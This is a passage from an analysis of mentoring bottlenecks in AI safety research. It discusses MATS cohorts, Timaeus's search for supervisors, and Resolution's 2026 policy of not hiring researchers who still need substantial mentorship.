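Murfet and Hoogland first mentored for MATS in the winter of 2023–24, while Murfet still worked at the university. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists both among sixteen new mentors. This was the fifth MATS cohort, and Hoogland had been a scholar in the third. MATS suited a small organisation because it supplied the offices, housing and research managers, and another charity paid the scholars' stipends.

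MATS admitted 63 of 429 applicants (about 15%) to the research phase that winter. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Rocket and colleagues call mentor time the limiting factor, and 95% of mentors said that an additional scholar would have slowed their own projects.

The same cohort also provides the best evidence that money can matter. MATS could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted that winter, even though it had made room for about eighteen more by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. Some mentors were evidently willing to give up research time for more scholars, and only a lack of funding prevented it. Paying for research managers can also save mentors a little time. The median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of MATS's research managers. If a manager added 10% to the 24 hours in the illustration, there would be room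 for one more newcomer.

The number of scholars who worked with Murfet and Hoogland is not public. The cohort averaged about three scholars per mentor, but newer mentors may have had fewer, because MATS sometimes gave an experienced mentor several places before giving a newer mentor one. Baker is their only scholar known to have later joined Timaeus, and one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

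Murfet and Hoogland offered another MATS stream after Murfet left the university, probably for the summer 2026 cohort. If so, the fellows worked with them while Timaeus was becoming part of Resolution. Neither the number of fellows nor what happened to them is public.

### Seminars, Discord and the search for research leads

The online seminars and the Discord server, a group chat open to anyone, reached far more people. The 2023 assistants could join a virtual SLT seminar and a reading group, and Timaeus planned online demo days that November for independent and junior researchers to present their work. A talk takes about as long to give to a hundred people as to ten, but audience members don't have to read a newcomer's proof, and a question on Discord gets answered only if someone with the knowledge has time to reply.

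Between five and ten people who responded to the *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* in 2023 asked about internships. The organisers promised to consider it, but there is no sign that they offered any. Interns would have cost little in wages but taken a lot of time to supervise. One commenter on the call advised hiring fewer assistants and paying them more, partly because the organisers would benefit from having fewer people to manage.

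Timaeus also tried to increase the number of supervisors. After its Oxford conference in November 2023, it ran a two-day programme that introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems. Another potential supervisor came through PIBBSS, which runs fellowships that bring researchers from other fields into AI safety. PIBBSS reported that one of its 2024 fellows planned to keep working with developmental interpretability researchers and might supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Over a career, one university supervisor could train more mathematicians than Timaeus ever employed.

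The most direct remedy was to hire a research lead. In January 2025 Timaeus advertised for one to mentor and develop its other researchers, among other duties, and also advertised for two scientists and an engineer. On the assumptions above, one more supervisor makes room for four more people, enough for the other three hires and one more. It is unclear whether Timaeus filled the lead post.

By April 2026 Timaeus was no longer running a dedicated search, but it still wanted to hear from senior people, especially those who had helped junior researchers become independent. It expected senior scientists to lead projects and mentor junior colleagues, and it pointed prospective leads to its new Research Fellows Program for established academics. The program was a sensible way to recruit supervisors who would not give up tenure, and a professor might have brought students too. But it began only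 weeks before the merger, and nobody has publicly named a fellow.

### Resolution's policy on early-career researchers

Resolution leaves most of this training to others. In its launch post of June 2026, it said it would hire experienced researchers at a range of levels but did not currently plan to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentorship. It acknowledged that this might unintentionally reduce opportunities for those people, which it called unwelcome. The founders think that new ideas will become more valuable as AI takes over more of the research, and that healthy sciences have always got many of their new ideas from contact between generations.

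The policy makes sense under the founders' timetable of two or three years. A newcomer who needs a year of teaching would use up a third to a half of that time before contributing much, and would take hours from people who could be directing AI agents.

The field may lose supervisors as well as junior posts if experienced researchers stop teaching when they join Resolution. They might otherwise have supervised doctoral students or taken on juniors at smaller organisations. Murfet is the clearest example of how much a supervisor can matter, since several of the people who built this subject were once his students. Resolution's staff may go on mentoring through MATS or universities, but Resolution did not commit to this in its launch post.

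The founders asked for suggestions on how to create postdoc-like positions elsewhere for younger researchers with their own ideas. They were also talking to organisations that focus on training and hoped to share their automation tools with them, though the security needed for access to the strongest AI models might make this difficult.

The policy is less clear for an established mathematician who has never trained a network. Such a person would need a good deal of teaching about experiments but is not early in a research career. Resolution's wording seems to exclude a new graduate but not a professor of geometry. Someone with a recent doctorate falls in between, and whether the policy excludes them may depend on the research director concerned.

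The agent foundations team plans to depart from the general policy. It will recruit more experienced researchers first, and Gillen says it will later hire interns and junior researchers, though without giving a date. This order fits the illustration, because experienced recruits add supervising hours before beginners need them. The team is the only part of Resolution known to have plans for beginners, but its work is far from SLT, so a geometer hoping to learn about learning coefficients would probably have to look elsewhere.

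MATS is the most obvious place to look for a supervisor. Its theory track covers agent foundations and the theory of interpretability, among other subjects, and MATS says it is for researchers with deep mathematical maturity. The autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks, with funded extensions of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension got one.

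The MATS Residency is a newer option for experienced researchers, and takes up to 30 people a year for six to 24 months. MATS (2026) designed one track for people moving in from neighbouring fields, including academics considering a sabbatical and recent PhDs who want an alternative to a postdoc. Applicants need a research record they can redirect towards AI safety, so the residency does not suit someone new to research. Applications for the winter intake closed on 31 October and next open in March 2027.
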